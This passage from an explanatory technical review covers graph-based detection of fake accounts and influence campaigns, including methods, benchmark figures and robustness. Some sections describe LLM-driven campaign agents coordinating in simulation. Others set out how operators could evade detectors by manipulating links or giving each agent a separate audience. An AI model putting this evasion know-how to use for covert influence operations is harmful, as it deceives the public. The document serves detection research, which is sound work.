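SybilRank can't use known fake accounts. *SybilBelief* (Gong, Frank and Mittal, 2013) uses both known real and known fake accounts as seeds, and runs loopy belief propagation with a coupling of 0.9. In simulations, one seed in each community was enough. If the investigator has only real seeds, SybilBelief picks some accounts at random, treats them as fake, and runs the algorithm. It repeats this several times and keeps each account's highest suspicion score. A few wrong labels among many real seeds do little harm, and a random pick that happens to be fake helps expose the fake accounts linked to it. More repetitions caught more fakes but also rejected more real accounts. Gong and colleagues had no actual fake accounts to test on.

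SybilSCAR uses the linear formula. Wang and colleagues, who developed it, tested all three on a Twitter network of 41.7 million accounts and 1.2 billion links. They treated the 205,355 suspended accounts as fake and the 36.2 million still-active accounts as real.

| Method | Seeds | How labels spread | ROC-AUC | Suspended accounts among the 10,000 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SybilRank | Real only | Short random walks | 0.37 | 0.33% |
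| SybilBelief | Real and fake | Loopy belief propagation | 0.76 | 77.5% |
| SybilSCAR | Real and fake | Linear formula | 0.80 | 95.8% |

About 0.6% of the labelled accounts were suspended, so picking at random would have been right about 0.6% of the time, and SybilRank did worse. The premise was weak here, since the suspended accounts had an average of 182 links each to active ones. SybilSCAR's 95.8% in its top 10,000 accounts is impressive, but those accounts included only about 5% of all the suspended ones. Its overall ROC-AUC of 0.80 implies that many of the others ranked below ordinary users.

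The ranking may also depend partly on the limit of 20 rounds that Wang and colleagues set, because by the condition above the scores should not settle. They used a link strength equivalent to w = 0.02. A network's largest eigenvalue is never smaller than the average number of links per account, which was 57.7 here, so w times the eigenvalue was at least 1.15.

Twitter suspends accounts for spam, scams and much else, so none of this measures accuracy on influence campaigns. The premise also needs care in a coordination network, because a co-action link, unlike a friendship, can form without a real person accepting it. A campaign account is linked to an ordinary account whenever both repost the same popular post. The corrections for popularity and chance described earlier therefore matter even more when labels will spread along the links.

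### Learning how neighbours should count

In the linear formula every link has the same fixed strength, and each account has a single number. Graph neural networks generalise both. They describe each account by a list of numbers, h, which might include its number of links and an embedding of its posts. One layer of a typical network updates the list like this:

h′(u) = σ( W₁ h(u) + W₂ × average of h(v) over the neighbours v )

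W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that the network learns from labelled accounts, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If each list contains only a score, W₂ is fixed, and σ leaves its input unchanged, the result is close to one round of the linear formula. With two layers, accounts up to two links away can affect a label. Learning the weights lets the network determine whether a suspicious neighbour is a bad sign and which combinations of features matter.

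Heeb, Plesner and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, used a graph attention network, which also learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They trained it on a small part of a network and tested it on the rest, using only links and seed labels. On a Twitter network of 269,640 accounts, their best version had a ROC-AUC of 0.85, against 0.80 for SybilSCAR. They also built a test network from Facebook friendships, with 20 links from each fake account to real ones. Their method scored 0.75 there, against 0.63 for SybilSCAR. When some of those links led to known real accounts or their neighbours, their method scored 0.77 and SybilSCAR 0.50.

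Four layers worked best on Twitter, but two worked best on the Facebook network, where eight lowered the score to 0.45, worse than guessing. Heeb and colleagues suspect that information does not need to travel far in such a dense network. An investigator who picks the wrong number of layers could lose the whole advantage over the simpler formula.

Heeb and colleagues argue that links have become the most reliable evidence now that generative AI can imitate human profiles, images and text. But like the studies described earlier, theirs did not test accounts that used a language model to choose their follows and replies.

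### ALETHEIA on Reddit and X

*ALETHEIA* (Saeed, King and Huang, 2025) applies a graph neural network to state-backed influence campaigns. Its Reddit data starts with 944 accounts that Reddit had attributed to a Russian campaign, 335 of which had posted. The researchers added ordinary users who had replied to these accounts or posted submissions with the same titles, and linked accounts that replied to each other or reshared each other's posts. The network had about 46,000 accounts and 273,000 links.

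The system describes each Reddit account by six measures of its position in the network, such as its number of links and its neighbours' average number of links. The description also includes an embedding of the account's latest 100 posts. A two-layer graph neural network called GraphSAGE combines each account's description with those of its neighbours, and a standard classifier assigns the label.

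| Evidence used on Reddit | Reported F1 |
|---|---|
| Text embeddings alone | 58.6% |
| Hand-made measures of interaction, from earlier work | 92.7% |
| Network position with GraphSAGE | 94.4% |
| Network position with GraphSAGE, plus text embeddings | 96.4% |

The earlier method also used links, since its hand-made measures included how often an account replied to known campaign accounts. The neural network performs modestly better.

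Saeed and colleagues studied campaigns on X from China, Iran, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Venezuela, active at various times between 2008 and 2019. The F1 without any text ranged from 95.5% for Venezuela to 99.6% for China and the Emirates, and averaged about 98%.

These figures probably make the detector look better than the F1 used so far would. Recall and ROC-AUC are identical in every row of the Reddit results, which happens when researchers compute ROC-AUC from yes-or-no predictions and average recall over both classes. If Saeed and colleagues did so, the best system's 93.7% recall combines nearly 100% for ordinary accounts with about 87% for campaign accounts, and F1 for campaign accounts alone would be about 93%. Text alone would have found only about 1% of campaign accounts.

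The X results have a bigger problem. The takedown archives contain the campaign accounts' posts but none from ordinary users. An ordinary account appears in the network only because a campaign account replied to, mentioned or retweeted it. Every recorded action therefore comes from a campaign account, and a model could do very well just by learning which accounts ever act. In the researchers' tests, measures based on the number of links contributed most. The researchers also added artificial links among the ordinary accounts and report that the model still picked out the campaigns. This is somewhat reassuring, but artificial links can't replace records of what ordinary users did.

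Saeed and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the Reddit accounts to training and 20% to testing, and repeated the test with ten different splits. They apparently did the same within each campaign on X. A test account's neighbours could therefore include training accounts from its own campaign. This resembles finding the rest of a network that a platform has already partly exposed. The study did not test detection of an unseen campaign or the effect of changes in behaviour over time. It did use a time-ordered split to predict future interactions, so a similar test of detection should be possible. The data also predates campaigns run with modern language models, and the ordinary users had all been in contact with the campaign or shared its posts.

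### How a wrong label spreads

In joint labelling, a mistake about one account can cause mistakes about its neighbours. Suppose account 1 in the five-account example is an ordinary user whom a moderator mislabelled. With the correct label, every score would be negative, including −0.147 for account 2 and −0.170 for account 3. The error raises these two scores to +0.135 and +0.121, so the method wrongly flags two more ordinary users.

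Wang and colleagues allow for doubtful labels by starting their seeds at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0. This changes little by itself, because Gatterbauer and colleagues show that shrinking all the seed scores by the same factor shrinks every final score by that factor, so every account keeps its sign and its place in the ranking. Giving doubtful seeds scores closer to zero than certain ones does help. If account 1 is doubtful and starts at +0.1, while account 5 is certain and stays at −0.5, account 3 ends up at +0.005, which is practically undecided.

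Having many seeds also helps, because correct labels can outweigh wrong ones. Wang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some seeds in a network built from Facebook data. SybilSCAR and SybilBelief still worked with up to 40% of the labels wrong, while SybilRank did worse than guessing when more than 20% were wrong. In simulations by Gong and colleagues, SybilBelief still worked with 49% of its labels wrong, though it missed about four times as many fake accounts as it did with correct labels.

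These tests scattered the errors at random, so most wrong seeds had correct ones nearby. Moderators' errors may be less evenly spread. If they mistake a community of sincere activists for part of a campaign, most of the seeds in that community will be wrong, and the method will extend the wrong label to the rest of it.

The ratio of fake to ordinary seeds also matters. Twitter's active accounts outnumbered its suspended ones by 176 to 1, and when Wang and colleagues drew seeds at random in that proportion, every method did worse than guessing. They got the results in the table only after discarding most of the ordinary seeds. Gong and colleagues found that SybilBelief missed many more fakes once one kind of seed outnumbered the other by more than ten to one.

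Errors can also start during the calculation, even if every seed is correct. Fan and Huang attribute part of this to how researchers usually train iterative classifiers. In training, the classifier is given the true labels of each account's neighbours, so it learns to rely on them. In use, it is given its own earlier guesses and relies on them just as heavily, so a few wrong guesses lead to many more. In some of their tests, iterative classification did worse than a classifier that ignored links. When the task was to separate horses from the background in pictures, it sometimes ended up labelling every pixel as background.

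Their remedy is to train the classifier on the same chain of guesses it will face in use. They compared the methods on research papers linked by citations, removing more and more of the words that describe each paper. With 90% of the words removed, accuracy on the training data fell to about 0.5 with the usual training but stayed around 0.9 with theirs. The improvement on new data was smaller, but still clear when the papers' own features were weak.

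Cautious inference also limits the damage from wrong labels. At first, only seed accounts and accounts with very confident labels influence their neighbours. The algorithm then admits less certain labels in stages, and it can withdraw any label that later evidence contradicts. An account whose label has a 55% probability therefore has no influence in the early rounds, when a mistake would spread furthest. However, the algorithm may miss campaign accounts that have only weak links to the seeds.

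Another safeguard is to run several classifiers and average their results. *An analysis of how ensembles of collective classifiers improve predictions in graphs* (Eldardiry and Neville, 2012) shows that this reduces errors from chance variation in the training data or the inference. Averaging would not remove an error that all the classifiers share, such as one caused by a wrong seed label.

### Choosing between labelling and clustering

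Joint labelling suits an investigator who has reliable seeds and wants to find the rest of a network. Clustering is the better start when nobody has identified any of the campaign's accounts, because the linear formula then gives no account a positive score, however tightly a group coordinates. Even with seeds from one campaign, the formula may miss a second campaign that has no links to the first.

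Joint labelling has the clearest advantage with small campaigns, which modularity can merge into larger communities. Because it doesn't form groups, a few seeds in a campaign of 50 accounts can still raise the scores of the others, as long as links to ordinary accounts don't outweigh the seeds. Joint labelling also gives each account its own score, so an investigator with time to review 100 accounts can choose the 100 with the highest scores, whereas a cluster may mix central and peripheral members.

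Clustering and joint labelling work well in sequence. An investigator can cluster the network first, check a few accounts in each suspicious group by hand, and use the results as seeds for labelling. The checks should cover ordinary-looking groups too, since labelling needs both campaign and ordinary accounts as seeds, preferably with at least one seed in every community. Labelling may then find campaign accounts that clustering put in the wrong group. But if the seeds came from the same links that labelling uses, high scores for the other members of a cluster are not independent confirmation, so the hand checks need other evidence, such as creation dates or login records.

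## Campaign accounts that mostly link to ordinary users

Joint labelling treats an account as more suspect when the accounts it links to are suspect, so it works only if campaign accounts link to each other more than chance predicts. They may not, because an influence operation has to reach ordinary people. If most of a campaign account's links lead to ordinary users, a method that assumes homophily may label it as ordinary too.

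### Measuring homophily

The basic measure is the in-group share, the fraction of a class's links that lead to accounts of the same class. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *BotSCL*, calculate it separately for bots and humans and for each type of link. For campaign accounts, the formula is

h = (links from campaign accounts to campaign accounts) / (all links from campaign accounts)

When campaign accounts are rare, the raw share of their links that go to other campaign accounts is misleading. If campaign accounts make up 1% of a network, an account that linked at random would have about 1% of its links to them. A share of 20% is therefore twenty times what would be expected by chance, even though the other 80% of the links go to ordinary users.

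Suppose every account in this network has ten links. Only about 0.8% of an ordinary account's links then go to campaign accounts. Now consider an account with two neighbours known to be campaign accounts and eight known to be ordinary. If each neighbour counts as independent evidence, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the account belongs to the campaign from a prior of 1% to about 53%, whereas a majority vote among its neighbours would label it ordinary.

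To compare networks with different shares of campaign accounts, an analyst can calculate the excess over chance:

e = (h − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the campaign's share of all accounts. The value of e is 0 if links are random and 1 if every link stays in the group. In the example, e is 0.19. For two groups of equal size, e is 2h − 1, which is the link strength w from the previous section.

A single figure for the whole network is even less informative than the raw share. With 1% campaign accounts and purely random links, 98% of links would join accounts of the same class, because nearly all of them would join two ordinary accounts. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives whole-network figures of 0.92 for MGTAB and 0.53 for TwiBot-20, two collections of labelled Twitter accounts. Bots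 make up 27% of the labelled accounts in MGTAB and 56% in TwiBot-20, so random links would give about 0.61 for MGTAB and 0.51 for TwiBot-20. TwiBot-20 is therefore close to random by this measure.

The share of accounts is only a rough baseline, since popular accounts attract more links. Modularity avoids this problem by counting link ends instead of accounts.

### Fake accounts that rarely befriended each other

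The best-known evidence against homophily comes from Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied 667,723 fake accounts that Renren had banned, many of which advertised products. Between 70% and 80% of the banned accounts (the paper gives both figures) had no friendship link to any other fake account.

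The largest connected group of fakes had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 friendships among themselves and 9.8 million with ordinary users. Other fakes made up 2.7% of the entries on their friend lists. Since about 0.56% of all users were fake, that is nearly five times the share expected if friendships were random. But this group consists of the accounts that had links to other fakes. If the remaining fakes had about as many friends each, the share for all fakes would be around 0.25%, or about half the share expected at random.

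Yang and colleagues argue that most links between fake accounts were accidental. The links appeared at random points in an account's life, whereas an operator who wanted a network would probably have created them at the start. The software running the accounts looked for popular users to befriend. Some fake accounts had become popular themselves and accepted nearly every request, so the software sometimes linked two fake accounts without the operator knowing.

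Although homophily had failed, the fake accounts' links still distinguished them from ordinary users. An ordinary user's first 50 friends form 1,225 possible pairs, and on average about 47 of those pairs were friends with each other. For fake accounts, the average was less than one pair. Ordinary users befriend people from the same school or workplace, while the fakes befriended strangers. Yang and colleagues combined this measure with how often an account sent friend requests and how many were accepted. Simple thresholds on these measures caught 98.7% of 1,000 fake accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 ordinary ones.

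Wu and colleagues found mixed results when they measured how often Twitter bots link to other bots. In TwiBot-20, where bots made up 56% of the labelled accounts, their in-group share was 75% for "following" links, well above chance, but only 29% for "follower" links. In the larger TwiBot-22, where 14% of accounts were bots, the share was 6% for "following" links and 17% for "follower" links. Wu and colleagues describe the bots in TwiBot-22 as highly heterophilic for both kinds of link, but compared with chance, only the "following" links are heterophilic, and the "follower" links are slightly homophilic.

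These benchmarks are imperfect guides to influence campaigns because their labels only separate bots from humans, so two bots with different owners count as the same class. A campaign's accounts might link closely to each other but not to any other bots. TwiBot-20 also labels only about 5% of its accounts, and the shares leave out every link to an unlabelled account.

### Agents that sought each other out

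Language-model agents have shown the opposite tendency in simulation. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 agents on a platform similar to Twitter. Ten were campaign agents instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed. At each of 50 time steps, every agent saw recommended posts and chose whether to post, comment, repost or follow.

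The researchers varied how much the campaign agents knew, and ran each setting three times:

- Common goal: they knew the aim but not who else was working towards it.
- Teammate awareness: they also knew which accounts were their partners.
- Collective decision-making: every five steps they also reviewed their results, proposed tactics and received a shared strategy.

The in-group share of reposts was 0.82 when agents had only a common goal, 0.96 when they knew their teammates, and 0.94 when they made collective decisions. The shares for comments were 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65, and the share for follows rose from 0.27 to 0.35. An agent choosing at random among the other 49 would have an in-group share of 9 in 49, or 0.18.

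The 0.82 is the most surprising of these figures because those agents did not know who their partners were. They apparently found each other just by looking for posts worth amplifying. The follow figures may understate the agents' preference for each other, because an agent can follow each of its nine teammates only once. If it follows 30 accounts, the in-group share cannot exceed 0.30.

The next table compares these results with the earlier ones.

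| Accounts | Link | Expected by chance | In-group share | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest linked group of fakes on Renren | Friendship | 0.56% | 2.7% | 4.8 |
| Bots in TwiBot-20 | Following | 56% | 75% | 1.4 |
| Bots in TwiBot-20 | Follower | 56% | 29% | 0.5 |
| Bots in TwiBot-22 | Following | 14% | 6% | 0.4 |
| Bots in TwiBot-22 | Follower | 14% | 17% | 1.2 |
| Simulated campaign agents | Repost | 18% | 82–96% | 4.5–5.2 |
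| Simulated campaign agents | Comment | 18% | 48–65% | 2.6–3.5 |
| Simulated campaign agents | Follow | 18% | 27–35% | 1.5–1.9 |

The main reason for caution is that nobody told the simulated agents to hide, so they had every reason to support each other openly. The platform was also tiny. One account in five belonged to the campaign, so agents were bound to see each other's posts, whereas ten accounts among millions might never do so. The results show what agents do by default, which is useful against a careless operator but provides little evidence about what happens when an operator tells the agents to keep apart.

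### The detectability threshold

Homophily can be real and still be too weak to reveal the groups. The theory uses an idealised random network of n accounts in two equal groups. Two accounts are linked with probability a/n if they are in the same group and b/n if they are not, so an account has (a + b)/2 links on average. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues conjectured in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks and its algorithmic applications* (2011) that links alone reveal the groups better than guessing only if

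(a − b)² > 2(a + b)

Mossel, Neeman and Sly proved in *Reconstruction and estimation in the planted partition model* (2012) that no method can beat guessing below this threshold. In 2013, two independent papers proved that efficient methods can beat guessing above it: *A proof of the block model threshold conjecture*, by the same three authors, and *Community detection thresholds and the weak Ramanujan property*, by Massoulié.

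The in-group share here is h = a/(a + b). If d is the average number of links per account, the condition becomes

|2h − 1| > 1/√d

With ten links per account, the right-hand side is 0.316. Links alone therefore do better than guessing only if more than about 66% of them, or fewer than about 34%, stay in the group. With 100 links per account, 55% is enough. Passing the threshold only guarantees a result better than guessing, which may still be far too inaccurate to act on.

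The condition comes from comparing how fast evidence and noise grow with distance. An account has about d accounts one step away, d² two steps away, and dᵏ at k steps. Each step multiplies the strength of the evidence from each account by 2h − 1, so the total evidence at k steps is proportional to dᵏ|2h − 1|ᵏ. The noise grows only as the square root of dᵏ, so the evidence outgrows it if d(2h − 1)² is above 1.

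Strong heterophily is also informative, because squaring removes the sign. If only 10% of links stay within the group, most of an account's neighbours belong to the other class, but most of those neighbours' neighbours belong to the account's own class. Two steps away, 82% of accounts share its class, the same as when 90% of links stay within the group. A method that models the pattern correctly can use either equally well, but one that assumes homophily would reverse the labels in the 10% case.

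### Why rare campaigns are different

This symmetry disappears when campaign accounts are rare. If all accounts have the same average number of links, the excess e replaces 2h − 1. With 1% campaign accounts and ten links each, known fast methods can find the campaign from links alone only if the in-group share exceeds about 32%. A share of 20% is too low, even though it is twenty times the share expected by chance. Caltagirone, Lelarge and Miolane showed in *Recovering asymmetric communities in the stochastic block model* (2016) that when group sizes are very uneven, the links can contain enough information to beat guessing below this limit, but no known fast algorithm can extract it.

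Heterophily is much harder to detect. Campaign accounts that never link to each other have an in-group share of 0% instead of 1%, and hardly any account would show the difference. By the same formula, each account would need about 9,800 links to make total avoidance detectable. Avoidance is therefore a strong signal only if campaign accounts make up a large part of the network, as in a dataset built around one hashtag they have flooded.

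Seed labels help because a link to a known account is direct evidence, which doesn't have to build up over many steps. In two equal groups with an in-group share of 55%, a majority vote among nine labelled neighbours is right about 62% of the time. Without labels, the links would provide no information about the groups unless each account had at least 100 of them. In the network with 1% campaign accounts and a 20% in-group share, an investigator who checked the neighbours of a known campaign account would find another campaign account in one of every five checks on average, compared with one in a hundred for accounts chosen at random.

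An account's own features, such as its age or posting hours, help in the same way as a weak seed. Differences in activity can help even without seeds. If campaign accounts follow far more people than ordinary accounts do, for example, the number of links helps identify them. The idealised network excludes this clue because all its accounts have the same average number of links.

### The Ising-model detector

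Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman (2018), in *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model*, built a detector for bots that repost humans. They studied Twitter discussions of six events, including the 2016 US election and the leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's French presidential campaign. In every dataset, bots reposted humans at a higher rate than they reposted other bots. In the discussion of the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, for example, bots reposted humans at an average rate of 0.99 and other bots at an average rate of 0.18.

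Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman call this heterophily, but humans also rarely reposted bots. In the Pizzagate data, humans reposted bots at a rate of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for bots reposting other bots. Humans had the lower rate in all six events.

The detector borrows the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet influence each other. It works in four steps:

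1. Give each repost link a weight that grows with the number of reposts. The weight is close to zero unless the first account reposts a lot and the second is often reposted.
2. Assign a cost to each possible pair of labels across the link. A bot reposting a human costs 0.4 times the weight, a human reposting a human 0.6, a bot reposting a bot 0.8, and a human reposting a bot 1.0.
3. Add up the costs for a complete labelling of the network. The labelling with the lowest total is the most probable.
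4. Find it with a minimum cut. Connect every account to two extra points, "bot" and "human", and find the cheapest set of connections to cut so that the two points are separated. The side on which an account ends up is its label.

A minimum cut quickly finds the exact best answer, but only if the penalties for the two same-class pairings add up to no more than those for the two different-class pairings. A model that assumes only that linked accounts tend to differ in class would violate this condition. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman avoid the problem by using the direction of the repost, giving a bot reposting a human a much smaller penalty than a human reposting a bot.

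Their published costs meet the condition exactly, since 0.6 + 0.8 equals 0.4 + 1.0. The cost of a link is therefore its weight multiplied by a number that starts at 0.6, falls by 0.2 if the reposting account is a bot, and rises by 0.4 if the reposted account is one. The two labels contribute to the cost independently, so the best label for each account can be found separately, a consequence the paper does not discuss. An account is labelled a bot if the total weight of the reposts it makes is more than twice that of the reposts it receives. The framework can label accounts jointly, but with these settings an account's label depends on its neighbours' activity and not on their labels.

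The Ising detector's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, against 0.71 to 0.84 for BotOrNot, an early version of Botometer. It did better on five of the six events and labelled networks of over 150,000 accounts in minutes. The test probably overstated its accuracy. Each event had only 19 to 30 hand-labelled bots, and the labellers considered how many of an account's posts were reposts. The test also included one to two thousand verified accounts per event as known humans. Verified accounts often belong to celebrities and news outlets, whom many people repost, so a rule based on reposts made and received would easily classify them as human.

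The same rule would do badly on the agents that Orlando and colleagues simulated, which mostly reposted each other and so, as a group, received nearly as many reposts as they made. A detector built for one pattern of links can miss the opposite one, so it makes sense to measure the pattern on known accounts before choosing a rule.

### Neural networks that can use contrast

Standard graph neural networks average an account's features with those of its neighbours. Suppose a feature is 0.9 for campaign accounts and 0.1 for ordinary ones, and a campaign account has nine ordinary neighbours and one campaign neighbour. The neighbours' average is 0.18. Averaging that with the account's own 0.9 gives 0.54, which blurs the difference between the classes. Subtracting it from 0.9 instead gives 0.72, while an ordinary account with only ordinary neighbours gets 0.

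In their survey of such methods, *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook*, Luan, Hua and colleagues (2024) use terms from signal processing, calling averaging a low-pass filter, which keeps what neighbours have in common, and subtraction a high-pass filter, which keeps how they differ. They also warn that some heterophily is benign, and that only certain heterophilic networks are a real challenge for a new method.

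For each feature and each link, BotSCL learns a weight between −1 and 1, so it can add a neighbour's feature or subtract it. Training also pushes accounts of the same class towards similar descriptions, even if they aren't linked. To show why they thought this approach necessary, Wu and colleagues deleted links between bots and humans from the data. The more they deleted, the more accurate four standard networks became. However, they needed the true labels to choose which links to delete, so the deletions gave the networks some information about those labels.

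BotHP, a system by He and colleagues, uses two encoders, which turn an account's data into a list of numbers. One combines the account's features with its neighbours'. The other uses only the account's own features, so misleading neighbours cannot affect its output. The system learns how much weight to give each encoder. It also groups accounts with similar descriptions wherever they are in the network, which could help find campaign accounts that avoid linking to each other.

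Adding this design to an existing detector, RGT, raised accuracy from 86.5% to 87.7% on TwiBot-20 and from 89.8% to 91.5% on MGTAB. Recall on MGTAB rose much more than accuracy, from 69% to 82%. He et al. also divided MGTAB into ten communities, trained on one at a time and tested on the others. Average accuracy was 1.7 points higher than RGT's.

These gains may not come from handling heterophily. If they did, removing the encoder that ignores links should have lowered accuracy much more on TwiBot-20, where links are nearly random, than on MGTAB, which is homophilic. Instead, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on TwiBot-20 and 0.8 on MGTAB. Removing the encoder that uses links lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on TwiBot-20 and 4.3 on MGTAB, so links were useful even where neighbours often had different labels.

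BotSCL did worse in a later comparison. The original paper reported an F1 of 0.62 on TwiBot-22, ahead of 0.58 for BotRGCN, an older network that doesn't correct for heterophily. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, tested both in their own setup and got 0.52 for BotSCL and 0.58 for BotRGCN. LightGBM, a standard classifier that used no network, scored 0.57.

CSC, their own system, combines separate scores from text, profile, behaviour and links, and reached 0.60. Most of that score did not depend on the links. In a related test, the best component without the network scored 0.590, the best network component scored 0.580, and the combination scored 0.594. Heterophily-aware networks may therefore be worth trying, but an investigator should always compare them with a classifier that ignores links.

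Qian and colleagues also replaced the text of selected bots with matched human text. The text classifier's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.68, while the network part stayed stable. This supports using links when a language model writes the posts. But they left the links unchanged, so the test doesn't measure what happens when agents also choose their links.

### Defending against changed links

An operator can also change links on purpose. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, did this and raised the rate of missed detections from 0 to above 90% in many tests. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes LLM-driven bots whose network looks more human than the fragmented networks of earlier simulated bots, and reports that this resemblance substantially weakened detectors based on graph neural networks.

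One defence is to train the detector for the worst case. Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, did this for an adversary who can change a fixed number of account attributes but not the links. Their method finds the best weights against the most harmful changes in a reasonable computing time, and they report that it can improve accuracy even when there is no adversary.

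*Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks* (Zhou and Vorobeychik, 2020) extended the idea to links. Its model scores a labelling by adding up evidence from each account's features and a bonus for every linked pair with the same label. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the true labelling score higher than any other by a clear margin. Robust training requires this to hold even after an adversary has added or deleted a limited number of links. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so Zhou and Vorobeychik minimise an upper limit on the error and prove a limit on how far the result can be from the best one.

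Suppose an account's features give it a campaign score of +2, and each link to an ordinary account subtracts 1. Three misleading links would bring the score to −1 and clear the account. If each link subtracts only 0.5, the score stays at +0.5 and the account is still flagged. Robust training therefore tends to limit the weight on links, so that a few of them can't change the result as easily. Zhou and Vorobeychik report that their robust model's accuracy fell gradually as more links changed, while the standard version deteriorated badly. The robust model also withstood these changes much better than a graph neural network, and was nearly as accurate as that network when no links had been changed.

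This protects a campaign's homophily from a limited number of changes, but doesn't help if there was no homophily to begin with. The bonus for linked accounts with the same label can shrink to zero but cannot become negative, so the model can learn to ignore links between campaign and ordinary accounts, but not to treat them as suspicious. To detect a campaign like the fake accounts on Renren, the model would have to rely mainly on other features.

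### Links that are costly to fake

Another defence is to trust links according to how hard they are for the operator to get. A campaign account can follow thousands of people without their consent, so its outgoing follows are weak evidence that it is ordinary. A friendship, which the other person has to accept, is stronger evidence.

Fake accounts can collect many links to ordinary users even when each link is hard to get. On Renren, ordinary users accepted 79% of each other's friend requests but only 26% of those from fake accounts. Yet the accounts in the largest group of fakes had about 155 ordinary friends each, because they sent so many requests. That number made them look well connected, but their low acceptance rate distinguished them from ordinary users, and sending more requests wouldn't have improved it. Only the platform can calculate this rate, because only it has records of which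 requests people refused or ignored.

Other relationships, such as friends who also know each other or long exchanges with established users, may be hard to obtain for similar reasons. An analyst can give these links more weight in joint labelling and give one-sided follows little or none. The weights need regular checks, since a link that was hard to obtain in 2011 may be easy to obtain now.

### When real replies become cheap

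Language models could make many of these links easier to form. A script that sends "great post!" to strangers gets few replies, but an agent can read a post, reply sensibly and keep a conversation going for weeks. Methods such as SybilRank rely on fake accounts having few links to real people, which would no longer hold if many ordinary users responded. This assumption was already unreliable on Renren and Twitter.

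It is still uncertain how much engagement agents can attract. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, ordinary agents reposted each campaign post 0.75 times on average when the campaign agents shared only a goal, and 1.19 times when they also planned together. Comments averaged about 0.33 per post in both cases. But the ordinary agents were language models too, and half of them were already sympathetic. IntelEye, the firm whose accounts the *New York Times* traced, said its agents' comments did little to raise engagement, though it had an interest in playing down their effect.

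Co-action links partly solve this problem because they don't depend on contact between campaign accounts. Suppose 50 campaign accounts never interact, but each replies to ten of the same 20 journalists. Any two of them have five targets in common on average. Two ordinary accounts that each reply to ten out of 2,000 popular users have only 0.05 in common on average. The campaign accounts would therefore form a dense group in the coordination network, even though they link only to ordinary users in the interaction network.

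There is some evidence that real campaigns behave like this. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman found that bots which rarely reposted each other concentrated on amplifying certain human users. Orlando and colleagues used the TF-IDF method described earlier to measure how similar their agents' reposts were, and found a similarity of 0.28 to 0.35 between campaign agents and 0.11 between ordinary ones. This result is weaker support than it looks, because the campaign agents mostly reposted each other's posts, and agents ordered to avoid each other would lose that part of the overlap. The ordinary agents also came from two opposing camps, so sincere supporters of the same candidate would be a fairer comparison.

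Easily generated replies are therefore a convincing objection to methods that trust an account because ordinary people talk to it, but a much weaker objection to methods that use co-action links, as long as the campaign concentrates on the same posts, people or claims. Most campaigns have some reason to do so, since making an opinion look popular requires many accounts to express it in the same place. But a campaign can instead give each agent its own audience and a different message, to persuade people one conversation at a time. Such a campaign would leave few links of either kind, and the Telegram experiment showed how quickly detection weakens when each account posts only one campaign message a day.

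## Campaigns that change over time and operators who adapt

Closely linked accounts may not stay linked. Clustering and joint labelling both use a network of past actions to infer what accounts are doing now, and this can lead to errors for several reasons. Ordinary users drift in and out of groups as their interests change. A new operator may run its accounts differently from the operators that platforms have already exposed. An operator whose accounts keep disappearing may deliberately change how its accounts behave.

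### Turnover in coordinated communities

Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior*, measured ordinary turnover on Twitter in the month before the 2019 British and 2020 American elections. They studied the 1% of users who retweeted most. For each seven-day window, with windows starting one day apart, they linked accounts that had retweeted the same posts, using the TF-IDF similarity described earlier, and dropped links that were not statistically significant.

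They then applied the multilayer clustering described earlier, with one layer for each time window instead of one for each type of link. The Leiden algorithm, an improved version of Louvain, clustered all the layers together. This let an account change communities from one week to the next, and nobody had to match each week's communities to the previous week's afterwards.

To measure turnover, they compared each community's membership with its membership in the first window:

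J = accounts in both windows / accounts in either window

A community of 100 that replaces 20 members has 80 accounts in both windows and 120 in either, so J is 0.67.

Some communities, such as one protesting against a rise in women's pension age, hardly changed. One of the communities supporting Labour almost doubled in five days, and a community of Hong Kong protesters who supported Trump lost more than half its size in about two weeks. Size alone was a poor guide to turnover. A community that accused Labour of antisemitism stayed about the same size because arrivals balanced departures, but its membership changed markedly. Among Republican supporters who spread conspiracy theories, many accounts joined and left in every window, but they were mostly the same accounts coming back.

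Tardelli and colleagues describe three types of member:

- Stationary members never leave their community. They made up about half of the British communities. In the American data they made up 62% and 39% of the two Republican communities, but only about 18% of the others.
- Influenced members move to a new community and stay there for the rest of the period, which must be at least a third of the month. Their share was highest, at 18%, in one of the Labour communities.
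- Volatile members move at least three times and spend less than a third of the month in any one community. They made up 18% of the Conservative community and about 40% of most American ones.

The accounts changed whose posts they retweeted, which is not enough to show that they were "influenced". In *Insights into using temporal coordinated behaviour*, Sartori, Tardelli and colleagues went on to analyse the messages that users were exposed to, which they call a first step towards measuring influence. Most moves were also between politically similar communities. When two communities retweet nearly the same posts, a few retweets may be enough for the algorithm to move an account from one to the other, so some of the turnover may reflect where the algorithm draws the boundary.

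Tardelli and colleagues don't assume that any of the election communities was a campaign, so their figures are most useful as a baseline for how much turnover to expect among people who are mostly not under anyone's control. Accounts run by one operator might be more stable, or less stable if the operator rotates them.

### What a single network hides

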